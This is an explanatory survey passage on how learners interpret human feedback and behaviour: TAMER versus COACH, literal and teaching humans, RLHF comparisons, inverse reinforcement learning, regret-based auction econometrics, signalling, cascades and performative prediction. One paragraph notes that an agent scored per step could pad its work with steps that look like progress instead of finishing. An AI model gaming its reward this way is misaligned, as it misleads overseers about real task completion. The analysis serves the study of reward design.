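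MacGlashan and colleagues then constructed a case in which praise reliably made TAMER stop doing the right thing. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. Suppose, for illustration, that TAMER's estimate was 6 for staying and 4 for moving. A single reward of 1 might lower the estimate for staying to 3.5, below the estimate for moving. In COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

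The trials are more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the trainer was a co-author of the paper and used strategies that COACH was designed to support. But the unlearning follows from the arithmetic, and could happen with any trainer who, like Ho's participants, gives less praise as the learner improves.

### Teachers who choose signals to inform

People also perform a task differently when they are demonstrating it to a learner, as Ho, Littman and colleagues found in two experiments for *Showing versus doing* (2016). A learner that knows this can draw stronger conclusions from the person's behaviour, but it will misinterpret that behaviour if the person was not teaching.

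Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake costs more. In their model, d is what the human does and r is the reward function the robot is trying to learn:

- A literal human just pursues the goal. She is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often but not always, with P(d | r) proportional to exp(β × reward of d). A larger β means fewer mistakes.
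- A literal robot applies Bayes' rule to that behaviour, so its belief in r is proportional to P(d | r) times its prior belief.
- A teaching human prefers actions that would lead the literal robot to the truth. Her probability of choosing d rises with the belief in r that d would give that robot.
- A teaching robot applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that it is watching a teaching human.

A robot that does not know whether it may walk on the grass starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5. If grass is allowed, a literal human picks grass or pavement equally often, while a teaching human always picks grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both pick the pavement. The robot then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one in three. If it assumes she is teaching, it puts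 that probability at zero. Wrongly assuming that she is teaching can therefore make the robot rule out the truth permanently, while wrongly assuming that she is literal only leaves it less certain than it could be.

Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any task in which human and robot share the same payoff. Write U(human, robot) for that payoff. Then:

U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching)

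The left-hand inequality holds because the teaching robot is by definition the best response to a teaching human. The middle one holds because a teaching human's feedback is meant to help a literal robot learn, so she does at least as well with that robot as a literal human does. The last holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. So a robot that mistakes a literal human for a teacher never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for a literal human.

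They then tested the models on demonstrations by 60 people from one of the *Showing versus doing* experiments. Some participants earned points only for themselves, and the rest knew that a learner would see their route. As the proof predicts, the teaching robot did worst with people who were not teaching. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, though that difference was not significant. Part of the reason may be that many of them did not teach consistently. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations, that mixture cut the teaching robot's accuracy to 90%, which is still too high to explain the whole result.

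A better model of the human did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still be worse for inferring what they want. This happens if it improves on actions that already reveal the goal but gets the ambiguous ones wrong.

### Comments and corrections in words

Words can make a teacher's intention clearer. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a ten-level game. The learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The teacher could see the values and sent messages after each level. Teachers mostly sent descriptions at first, such as which colours were valuable, and shifted towards evaluations like "good job" as the learner improved. When learners scored badly on level 6, the trend reversed. This suggests that teachers were responding to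 performance and not just running out of things to describe.

A learner should apply praise, corrections and descriptions to different things. Sumers and colleagues built learners that estimate how positive a comment is, then adjust the values of whatever it refers to. "Good job" refers to the shapes the learner has just collected. A correction such as "top left would have been better" refers to shapes it left behind, and a description such as "yellow is bad" refers to the colour itself. A learner that applied every comment to its last action would treat that correction as praise for where it actually went.

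Another version of the model assumed that teachers mention the features that matter. If a teacher said only "pink circles", it took this as praise for pink circles and lowered its value estimates for features the teacher hadn't mentioned. With live teachers, this version earned 42.8% of the maximum score, compared with 34.7% for the literal version. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, earned 44.3%.

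This appears to contradict Milli and Dragan's warning, but everyone sending messages in the game had the job of teaching. It can still be unclear how widely each message applies. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked 99 people to advise tourists picking mushrooms. People tended to name a mushroom to pick when a tourist would visit only one patch, and to describe a feature, such as what spots are worth, when more patches lay ahead. A learner can use that pattern to infer both how far ahead the speaker is thinking and what the speaker values. A learner that did this earned an average of 0.94 on future patches, against 0.79 for one that took the words literally. Two learners that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. Estimating how far ahead the speaker was thinking therefore worked better than assuming it, at least with people who were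 all trying to help and who picked their messages from a menu.

### What this means for preference comparisons

RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. For language models, the judgement is usually a choice between two outputs, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a very limited way to give feedback. It does have one strength. A Boltzmann-rational rater prefers output A to output B with this probability:

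P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference in reward affects a comparison, so a strict rater and a generous one with the same preferences make the same choices. The record also shows which outputs were compared. In the three-action example, the middle action beats the worst and loses to the best, without contradiction. A thumbs-up on a single answer lacks this context. Someone used to bad answers may approve of a middling one that someone used to good answers would reject, so the training data can contain opposite labels for the same text.

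A rater's choice between two outputs can still depend on the learner. Metz and colleagues treat feedback as depending on the state of the person (such as how much she knows and how tired she is), the interface and the agent. For example, a rater might prefer a short, unsourced answer to a long, sourced one, then change her mind after reading fifty well-sourced answers from a newer model. A team that pools her old and new choices assumes that she applied one standard throughout. It can check this assumption by recording the model version with every judgement and showing her a few fixed pairs again after each update. The grid and robot experiments do not show how large such shifts are among people who rate text, so the team has to measure them.

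The reward reading returns later in RLHF, when the model is trained to maximise a reward learned from people's choices. If people judge whole answers, each answer gets one score and there is no loop to exploit. But if an agent works in many steps and the team adds up a score for each, the agent has the same incentive as the dog on the path, because extra steps that each look like progress could add up to a higher score than finishing the job.

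### Signs of a wrong reading

If praise keeps rising while the number of finished tasks does not, the learner is probably treating comments as reward. In Ho's experiments, every kind of learner spent most of its time on the path by the end, and only a count of completed routes showed which ones had learned the task. The team therefore needs to measure completion independently of the praise.

A learner that takes an action less often after praise for it may have the same flaw as TAMER, which treats fading feedback as a fixed score. The team can check for this if the logs record the probability of each action before and after feedback. If an action draws praise early in training and criticism later, a permanent label is the wrong model of the feedback. If praise for a mastered action levels off well above zero, the advantage formula is only approximately right, and continued praise does not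 prove that there is more to gain.

Overestimating how much someone is teaching is harder to spot, because the learner becomes confident about things the person never meant to address. Milli and Dragan showed that a learner can make this mistake even if it predicts well what people will do next. A better check is to give some people a known goal, have them teach it, and see whether the learner infers it correctly. If the literal and teaching versions of the learner do about equally well, the literal one is safer.

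## Inferring what agents want from what they do

Many agents never give the learner a judgement. A viewer may never rate a video, but she still chooses which ones to watch and which to finish. An advertiser bids for a place beside search results without telling the search engine what a click is worth to it. An observer has to infer what these agents value from what they do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning when it concerns one agent, and inverse game theory when several agents affect each other's payoffs.

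### From choice frequencies to reward gaps

Take a viewer who repeatedly chooses between a cookery video and a tennis video. If she is Boltzmann-rational, rearranging the earlier formula for preference comparisons gives the gap between the two rewards:

gap = ln(P(cookery) / P(tennis)) / β

If she picks cookery 80% of the time, the gap is ln(4)/β, or about 1.39/β. We can't work out the gap and β separately from her choices alone. A viewer who strongly prefers cookery but often picks carelessly can produce the same 80/20 split as one who slightly prefers it and rarely picks carelessly. We also can't tell whether she enjoys either video, because only the gap affects her choices.

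The formula also assumes that she chose in the same way throughout. Suppose she was new to the service and made her first 100 choices at random to explore it, then made the next 100 in an 80/20 split. The pooled record is 65/35, which implies a gap of 0.62/β, less than half the true gap of 1.39/β. If she has finished exploring and keeps to the 80/20 split, the estimate rises to 1.21/β after 1,000 choices in total and to 1.37/β after 10,000. An observer who can't wait for more data can compare the early and late choices, and drop the early ones if they differ.

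In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated what happens when an observer ignores the fact that an agent is learning. Their agents moved around a five-by-five grid, and the observer had to infer which of 25 reward functions an agent had, starting with a 4% probability for each. When the observer treated a learning agent as fixed, the probability of the correct function was still barely above 4% after 181 trips. Treating a fixed agent as a learner did about as badly. Mistakes about the details of the learning mattered much less. One setting controlled how far the agent relied on its own estimates of future reward, and its true value was 0.5. Observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the correct function a probability of at least 20%.

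Learning can even make an agent's preferences easier to infer. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. If both actions produce fruit at random, an experienced agent has no reason to prefer either, so an observer can't infer its taste in fruit from its choices. An agent that hasn't yet learned that the fruit is random will tend to repeat an action that just produced an apple if it prefers apples, and to switch if it prefers bananas. An observer who sees both the fruit and the choices can infer the preference from when the agent switches. In the grid, learning agents were more informative than fixed ones when their choices were noisy (β = 2), and less informative when their choices were precise (β = 10).

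### What a learning agent reveals

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can guarantee while the agent is still learning. The agent acts for T rounds and sees its rewards. The observer sees only the actions and guesses the agent's reward function in every round. In one case, the observer knows only that the agent is no-regret, meaning that its total regret is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T.

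The observer can find a good action for such an agent by copying the agent's last one. In each round, it guesses that this action is worth 1 and every other action 0, and so loses exactly what the agent lost one round earlier. In the first round, it has nothing to copy and loses at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The observer's total regret is therefore at most 1 + f(T). If the agent's regret over 1,000 rounds is 50, the observer's is at most 51. In a task with several situations, the observer copies the agent's last action in each one, and the bound becomes |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of situations.

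Copying an agent does not reveal how much it values anything, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee this either. Suppose an agent with two actions always takes the first. It has no regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, and none if both are 0.5, so an observer cannot tell from its actions which rewards it has. Treated as points on a plane, the two reward functions are 0.71 apart, so every guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them. Over 1,000 rounds, the error for at least one of them adds up to more than 350. Similarly, an observer who has only seen a viewer watch her favourite channel cannot tell whether she would happily watch another or leave if it closed.

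The proof covers the worst case among all no-regret agents. An observer who knows the agent's algorithm can sometimes do better. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows this for agents that explore and then settle. One such algorithm tries all remaining options equally often and drops an option once its average reward is at least 2√(2 ln T / n) below the best, where n is the number of times each remaining option has been tried. With T = 10,000, an option dropped after 400 tries was behind by about 0.43, and one dropped after 1,600 tries was behind by about 0.21. The observer can therefore infer the size of the gap from when the agent drops an option, without seeing any rewards.

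Low regret alone is not enough to infer an agent's rewards from its choices. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best. This agent is also no-regret, but it explores the same way whatever the rewards are, so its choices reveal only its favourite option. They also prove that the error in estimating an option's reward cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent tries that option. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many tries, so an agent that quickly abandons poor options leaves less evidence about them. The method suits software whose algorithm is on record, such as a program that runs battery-charging experiments, but no such record exists for a viewer.

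The second kind of agent in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on its current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates converge to the truth. Its choice frequencies do reveal reward sizes. If p(a) is the share of past rounds in which the agent took action a, the observer's estimate is:

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all actions)

For the 80/20 viewer, this gives +0.69/β for cookery and −0.69/β for tennis, which is the same gap of 1.39/β. The observer has to know β and fix the sum of the rewards (here at zero), because it cannot infer either from the choices. The agent must also have taken every action at least once. The estimates converge because the agent's early, ill-informed choices make up a shrinking share of the record, as in the example of 10,000 choices. The guarantee is weakest for rare actions, because a few more or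 fewer choices greatly change the logarithm of a small share.

| What the observer wants | Agent known only to be no-regret | Agent converging to Boltzmann-rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly best action | Proved: loss of at most 1 + f(T) | Conjectured bound |
| The agent's choice probabilities under the true rewards | Impossible in general | Conjectured bound |
| The sizes of the rewards | Impossible in general | Proved, if β is known |

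The entries are the same for tasks with one situation and with several, apart from the |S| in the bound. Under the conjectures, the error in choice probabilities grows no faster than β√T, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of actions and situations. This would imply a bound on the loss from choosing actions. The proved result already gives some assurance, because the action with the highest estimated reward is nearly best when the estimates are close to the truth. The conjectured bounds would be stronger, since they don't get worse when some actions are rare.

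People may not fit either model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent has to know its rewards exactly, even though its choices are somewhat noisy. If someone is wrong about what she would enjoy and has no reason to correct the mistake, the formula will misestimate her rewards for as long as the mistake lasts.

### Inferring bidders' values from low regret

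Search engines sell advertising slots by auction, usually a generalised second-price auction (GSP). Each advertiser bids an amount per click and pays the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. An advertiser's best bid can be below what a click is worth to it, so the search engine cannot read values directly from bids. Economists used to assume a Nash equilibrium and calculate the value that would make each bid a best response. Equilibrium is a strong assumption when competitors and search traffic change every day.

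Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replaced it with the assumption that bidders have low regret. For every other bid that the advertiser could have made throughout, its value per click v must satisfy:

v × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

ΔP is the number of extra clicks the other bid would have won, ΔC is the extra cost, and ε is the regret that the observer allows. Suppose an advertiser's bids won 100 clicks for $50, and the observer at first allows no regret. A higher bid would have won 140 clicks for $90. The advertiser passed up 40 extra clicks at $1 each, so a click is worth at most $1 to the advertiser. A lower bid would have won 60 clicks for $20. The advertiser paid $30 to keep the other 40 clicks, so a click is worth at least 75 cents. If the observer allows $5 of regret, the bounds widen to 62.5 cents and $1.125.

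Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs (v, ε) that fit the record the rationalizable set. As a single estimate, they take the value that requires the least regret relative to what the advertiser could have earned. They applied the method to a week of data from nine accounts on Microsoft's Bing that changed their bids often. About 30% of the accounts' listings were consistent with almost no regret. The rest were spread fairly evenly up to a regret of 40%, which suggests that many advertisers were still learning. On average, bids were about 60% of the inferred values. The study could not check the inferred values because the data did not include the true ones.

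The method requires knowing what would have happened under other bids. A search engine can work this out by rerunning past auctions, as long as rivals would not have changed their own bids in response. A video service has a harder task because it doesn't know what a viewer would have watched from a page it never showed her.

An analyst who chooses the value that minimises regret also interprets the agent's behaviour as favourably as possible. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulation in which sellers' prices settled above the competitive level. The sellers passed an audit conducted without knowledge of their costs, because the same prices would have been competitive if their costs had been higher.

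### Tests against known values

Researchers can check these methods by running an experiment in which they assign the values themselves. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016), 120 people competed in groups of five in simulated ad auctions, one every second for 25 minutes. The researchers gave the five members of each group values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. The players never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as time went on. The low-regret method was still at least as accurate as the equilibrium methods.

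However, players with low values had high regret. In the second half of the game, players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. The values were assigned at random, so the players' characteristics cannot explain the difference. Nisan and Noti suggest that low-value players were frustrated at winning poor slots and kept bidding too much. An observer who assumes low regret will therefore make larger errors about the players who are doing badly.

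In a later paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), Nisan and Noti allowed for such mistakes. Their method averages all candidate values instead of picking the one with the lowest regret. Each value's weight is proportional to exp(−λ × regret), so values with lower regret count for more.

They illustrate it with a game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Down pays the first player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up pays an unknown x against Left and nothing against Right. In one session, the second player chose Left 68% of the time and the first player chose Up 11% of the time. In a Nash equilibrium, Up and Down would pay the first player the same on average, so 0.68x = 9.32 and x = 13.7. Among whole numbers, x = 13 gives the lowest regret, 0.12. Regret is 0.33 at x = 10 and 1.47 at x = 16. Choosing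 Up 11% of the time would therefore be a small mistake if x were 10 and a much larger one if x were 16, so 10 is more plausible. With λ = 3, the weighted average is 10.2, and the true value was 10.

The same pattern held across their data from 108 sessions of such games and from the auction experiment. The table gives each method's root mean square error. VCG is an auction format in which bidding one's true value is always best.

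| Data | Equilibrium | Lowest regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Ad auctions, VCG | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Ad auctions, GSP | 9.73 and 9.87 (two methods) | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Guessing 33 coins for everyone, without looking at the bids, would have given an error of about 8.5 in the auctions. That is lower than the error of either equilibrium method under the GSP format. This suggests that part of quantal regret's advantage comes from averaging, which pulls estimates towards the middle of the candidate values and so avoids very large errors.

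Nash equilibrium is also a weak baseline, because people often don't play it. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) uses the data from the two-player games to compare quantal regret with four equilibrium models that allow for human error. Quantal regret had an error of 2.32 in this analysis and the four models had errors of 2.39 to 2.82, but only the difference from one of the weaker models was statistically significant. The four models also came within 3 points of the true value slightly more often (82% to 85%, against 81%). The best of them assumes that players respond to a small sample of their opponent's past actions. There is therefore good evidence for dropping Nash equilibrium, but little for preferring quantal regret to other models of human error. Quantal regret is easier to apply to a new setting, since it doesn't require a new equilibrium analysis.

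Outside the laboratory, researchers can test only whether the inferred values help predict behaviour. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, ran this test on two weeks of Bing data covering thousands of bidders. A low-regret model predicted bids about as well as standard forecasting methods that ignored bidders' motives when the market was stable, and significantly better when it changed. It also beat a model in which bidders always best-respond to the latest conditions. Predictions improved further when the model allowed bidders to value being seen as well as being clicked on. If bidders do value being seen, an estimate of "value per click" that leaves out visibility mixes the value of clicks with the value of being seen.

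### What observation alone cannot settle

When several agents interact, an observer can always explain their behaviour by assuming that none of them cares about the outcome, because any behaviour is an equilibrium if every payoff is zero (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*). The observer therefore has to restrict the possible payoffs in advance, for example by assuming that advertisers want clicks. Noise also makes inference harder. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, handle it by choosing the payoffs that minimise how much the players could have gained by deviating. Their approach is similar to the low-regret method, and it stayed accurate on noisy simulated data where an older approach failed.

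A learner can find out more about what agents want by changing their situation than by only watching them. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) studies a moderator who learns about players' payoffs from how they respond to its recommendations, including when they are not in equilibrium. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses payments. If an agent responded only to the current payment, the learner could raise the payment for the agent's less preferred option until it switched, and a switch at $3 would mean that the agent valued the two options $3 apart. But a no-regret agent also responds to payments from earlier rounds, so it may switch late or early.

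In Zhang and colleagues' solution for a single agent, the observer keeps adjusting the payments to minimize the agent's total reward, while the agent tries to maximize it. They balance when the payments cancel the agent's preferences. If one option is worth $5 to the agent and the other $2, the average payment for the second ends up $3 higher. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works against any no-regret algorithm. The number of rounds needed for a precision of ε grows with 1/ε², and the cost of the payments grows with the number of rounds.

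Even payments reveal only how much more an agent values one of its own options than another. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) also derives this limit. An advertiser may hate a rival's campaign, but its bids will not show this if none of them changes how much the campaign bothers it. Similarly, a viewer's choices can show which video she prefers on a redesigned page, but not whether she wishes the service had kept the old page.

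### Costly signals and cheap talk

The methods so far assume that agents' behaviour honestly reflects what they want. Agents who know that someone is learning from their behaviour may change it, as did the listeners who believed that likes counted. Economists have worked out when an observer can still learn from signals that agents choose in order to influence the observer.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) analyses costly signals. An employer would pay 2 to a productive worker and 1 to a less productive one, but can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the productive worker 0.5 and the less productive worker 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's wage by 1, so the productive worker will meet it if y is below 2, and the less productive worker won't if y is above 1. Any requirement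 between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two types, even if education teaches nothing useful.

A costly signal is informative when it is worth sending only for those who have the quality in question. If a unit of education cost both workers 0.5, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Watching a two-hour film to the end meets the condition fairly well, because sitting through it is harder for someone who is bored. A click takes everyone about the same effort, which is one reason clickbait can collect so many clicks. Watch time stops being a costly signal when videos play automatically and the viewer has fallen asleep.

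Words and ratings take almost no effort to give, but *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows that such cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides' interests are close enough. Suppose a viewer knows how much she likes a new channel, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every level equally likely. The service wants to give the channel a share of her page equal to that number, and she wants that share plus d. Each side's loss is the squared distance from its preferred share. If the service believed her rating, she would always add d to the true number. The service would then correct for this, and she would exaggerate more.

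She can still report honestly if the report is coarser. With d = 0.1, she can say "low" when her liking is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The service responds with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3 she wants a share of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she prefers the low response below that line and the high response above it, and has no reason to misreport. With two messages, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2d, which reaches zero at d = 0.25. Once d is that large, no message carries any information. A service that offers a hundred-point scale to users with d = 0.1 will get at most two levels of information from it. It may get none, because there is always another equilibrium in which the service ignores what users say and they have no reason to say anything meaningful.

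### Reading silence

An agent's silence is evidence only if the agent would probably have spoken up in other circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of viewers who enjoy a video press "like", and 2% of those who don't enjoy it press the button by accident or habit. Not pressing it then multiplies the odds that a viewer enjoyed the video by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, which is almost no change. Silence is much stronger evidence when restaurants can choose whether to display a hygiene certificate. If 95% of those with a top grade display it, and 5% of the others display something that looks like it, an empty window multiplies the odds of a top grade by 0.05/0.95, or about one nineteenth. A service that trains on every unpressed "like" button as a mild dislike treats the viewer's silence as if it were as informative as the restaurant's.

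### Information cascades

When people can see what others chose, a long run of identical choices may contain very little evidence. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) explains why, as does a paper from the same year by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who named the effect an informational cascade.

Suppose people choose one after another between A and B. One option is better for everyone, and each is equally likely to be that one. Each person has a private signal that is right two times in three, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals.

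1. The first person follows her signal and chooses A. Everyone can infer that her signal was for A, so the odds are 2 to 1 for A.
2. The second person also chooses A. If his signal had been for B, the odds would have been even, and suppose that in a tie people follow their own signal. His choice therefore shows that his signal was for A too, and the odds rise to 4 to 1.
3. The third person's signal is for B, which halves the odds. They are still 2 to 1 for A, so she chooses A.

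The third person would have chosen A whatever her signal was, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. The fourth person faces the same odds of 4 to 1 and also chooses A, as does everyone after that. An observer who counted ten choices of A as ten independent signals would put the odds at 1,024 to 1, when they are 4 to 1. If people toss a coin to break ties, the third person's odds are only 1.25 to 1, but the cascade still begins.

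The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again. One cascade in five therefore settles on the worse option, however many people join it. But cascades are easy to break, because they rest on little evidence. If everyone has been choosing A, and the next person is known to have a signal that is right nine times in ten, a signal for B makes the odds 9 to 4 that B is better. She will then choose B, and everyone after her will learn something from her choice.

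A video service that shows view counts can create this problem in its own data. To avoid it, the service can hide the counts from a random group of viewers and learn from their choices. It should also record what each person could see when choosing, since a choice made before the count appeared is stronger evidence of what the person wants than the same choice made afterwards.

### Four questions about a signal

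An observer can ask four questions before training on an indirect signal. Suppose a new cooking channel gets 5,000 likes on its first day.

1. **Who could have sent this?** The likes could come from viewers who enjoyed the videos, from the owner's friends or from automated accounts. If any of these could produce the same 5,000 likes, the total cannot tell them apart. The service can look at something that would differ between them, such as whether the accounts watched the videos first.
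2. **What would they gain?** A viewer gains better recommendations and the owner gains an audience. If a like costs the owner's friends as little as it costs a real fan, it fails Spence's condition, and the service should give more weight to behaviour that would be expensive to fake.
3. **What would they have done otherwise?** An account that likes everything it opens provides no evidence about this channel. The service can compare each account's likes here with its likes for other new channels, or show the videos to some randomly chosen viewers.
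4. **What is missing from the record?** The 5,000 likes leave out the people who saw the channel and scrolled past, the videos that competed with it on the page, and any like count that was already visible. If the service did not log these, it should start doing so before it treats the likes as a measure of taste.

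## Retraining a model that changes its own data

A service that interprets its signals correctly still has to train on them, and each model it deploys can change the data for the next one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the standard remedy is to retrain on fresh data and deploy again. Depending on the conditions, the successive models settle down, swing back and forth, or grow without limit. Even if they settle, the resulting model may still be bad.

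### Stable models and optimal models

The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that will arrive if the service deploys a model with settings θ. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced performative prediction, used the map to define two goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model fits its data better, so that retraining on those data gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model itself would produce:

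- θ is stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other θ′
- θ is optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other θ′

A team can check the first condition by retraining. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the second is harder to check, because it means comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data it would have produced.

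Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable model and the optimal model can differ. Their example can be adapted to a video service that predicts a click with probability 0.5 + θ on cookery videos and 0.5 − θ on tennis videos. The service shows a video more prominently when it predicts more clicks, so the true probability of a click is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ for cookery and 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2θ for tennis. The stable model has θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. It predicts that viewers will click on cookery videos 75% of the time, and they do. The optimal model has θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.33. It predicts 83% for cookery, but viewers click only 77% of the time.

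The optimal model is therefore wrong about the viewers, yet its average squared error is 0.183, lower than the stable model's 0.188. Its exaggerated predictions push click rates further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A model can achieve a low loss on data it influences by making people more predictable.

In another of their examples, no stable model exists. Suppose a school predicts a student's risk of dropping out, θ, and helps the student if θ is above 1/2. Students always graduate if they get help and always drop out otherwise. The outcome z is 1 for dropping out and 0 for graduating, and the loss is (z − θ)². If the school predicts 0 for every student, it helps no one and they all drop out. It then retrains and predicts 1, so it helps everyone and they all graduate. Every retraining switches the prediction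 between 0 and 1, and the loss is always 1, the worst possible.

The optimal prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. But 1/2 is not above the cut-off, so nobody gets help and every student drops out. A prediction of 0.51 would have a slightly higher loss (0.26), but every student would graduate. The prediction of 1/2 is optimal only for the loss the team chose, which measures prediction error and not the number of dropouts.

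### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if this ratio is below 1:

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity

- **Sensitivity** is how far the data can move when the model's settings move by one unit. It uses the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the examples in one dataset to turn it into the other.
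- **Smoothness** is how much a change in the data can change the gradient of the loss, which is the pull on the settings during training.
- **Strong convexity** is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit. With a sharper curve, the same pull moves the model less.

In one round of retraining, a change in the model changes the data, the new data change the pull, and the pull moves the next model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. Ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of at least about a thousand if ρ is 0.5, but halving it can take about seventy rounds if ρ is 0.99.

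Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions does not hold. In the school example, sensitivity has no upper limit, because an arbitrarily small move across 1/2 changes every outcome. Farina and Perdomo argue that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cut-off, though the Wisconsin study did not establish one. When the conditions do hold and the loss does not change too steeply, all stable and optimal models lie close together, so a team that retrains would gain little by searching for the optimum.

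### A strong response with a stable signal

Many services have a strong influence on their data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analysed this case with a model simple enough to work by hand. Suppose that a service predicts how many minutes above or below average people will watch a video. What they actually watch is, on average, s + b × prediction. The stable signal s is the part that does not depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and b is the feedback strength. The service minimises squared error plus a penalty of δ × prediction², a form of regularisation that pulls predictions towards zero. Each retraining then gives:

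next model = (s + b × current model) / (1 + δ)

Here ρ is the size of b divided by 1 + δ. With s = 1, b = 2 and no penalty, successive models predict 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Each higher prediction moves the video to a better place on the page, people watch it more, and the next model predicts more still. With δ = 4, the predictions go 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and settle at 1/3. Any δ above 1 would have stopped the growth.

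For a video with s = 1, the settled model predicts that people will watch 1/3 of a minute above average, which is far too low, since they watch 1 + 2/3 minutes above average. But it still puts videos in the right order, with predictions of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for videos with s = 1, 2 and 3. Hardt proves that suitable regularisation recovers these proportions however large a positive b is. The proportions are enough to rank videos, but not to forecast how many minutes of advertising to sell.

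Convergence can still be slow. Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on the quality of the item. Without regularisation, predictions eventually match the quality, but an early error shrinks by only a tenth per round. Removing nine tenths of the error takes 22 rounds, or almost two years for a service that retrains monthly.

For the predictions to rank videos correctly, b must also be about the same for every video. Under Hardt's formula for varying feedback, each prediction settles at s / (1 + δ − b). With δ = 4, a video with s = 1 and b = 4 settles at 1, while a better one with s = 2 and b = 1 settles at 0.5. A service could therefore rank a worse video above a better one if people watch the worse one mainly because it is at the top of the page.

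In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn that adding regularisation to force convergence can remove the meaningful equilibria. In Hardt's example, the value 1/3 is stable only for a modified problem in which large predictions are penalised, not for the original one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the service needs the predictions for. If it needs only their order, Hardt offers an alternative to the penalty, rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. This also converges to the right proportions for any positive b that is the same for every video, provided the starting model is not exactly the reverse of the signal.

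### Recovering the feedback strength from three models

Three successive models are enough to work out b, and then s:

b = (1 + δ) × (third − second) / (second − first)

s = (1 + δ) × second − b × first

In the run with δ = 4, the first three models are 0, 0.2 and 0.28. The ratio of the two steps is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, so b = 5 × 0.4 = 2 and s = 5 × 0.2 − 0 = 1. The service can then calculate the stable model of the original problem, s / (1 − b) = −1, without waiting for the models to settle.

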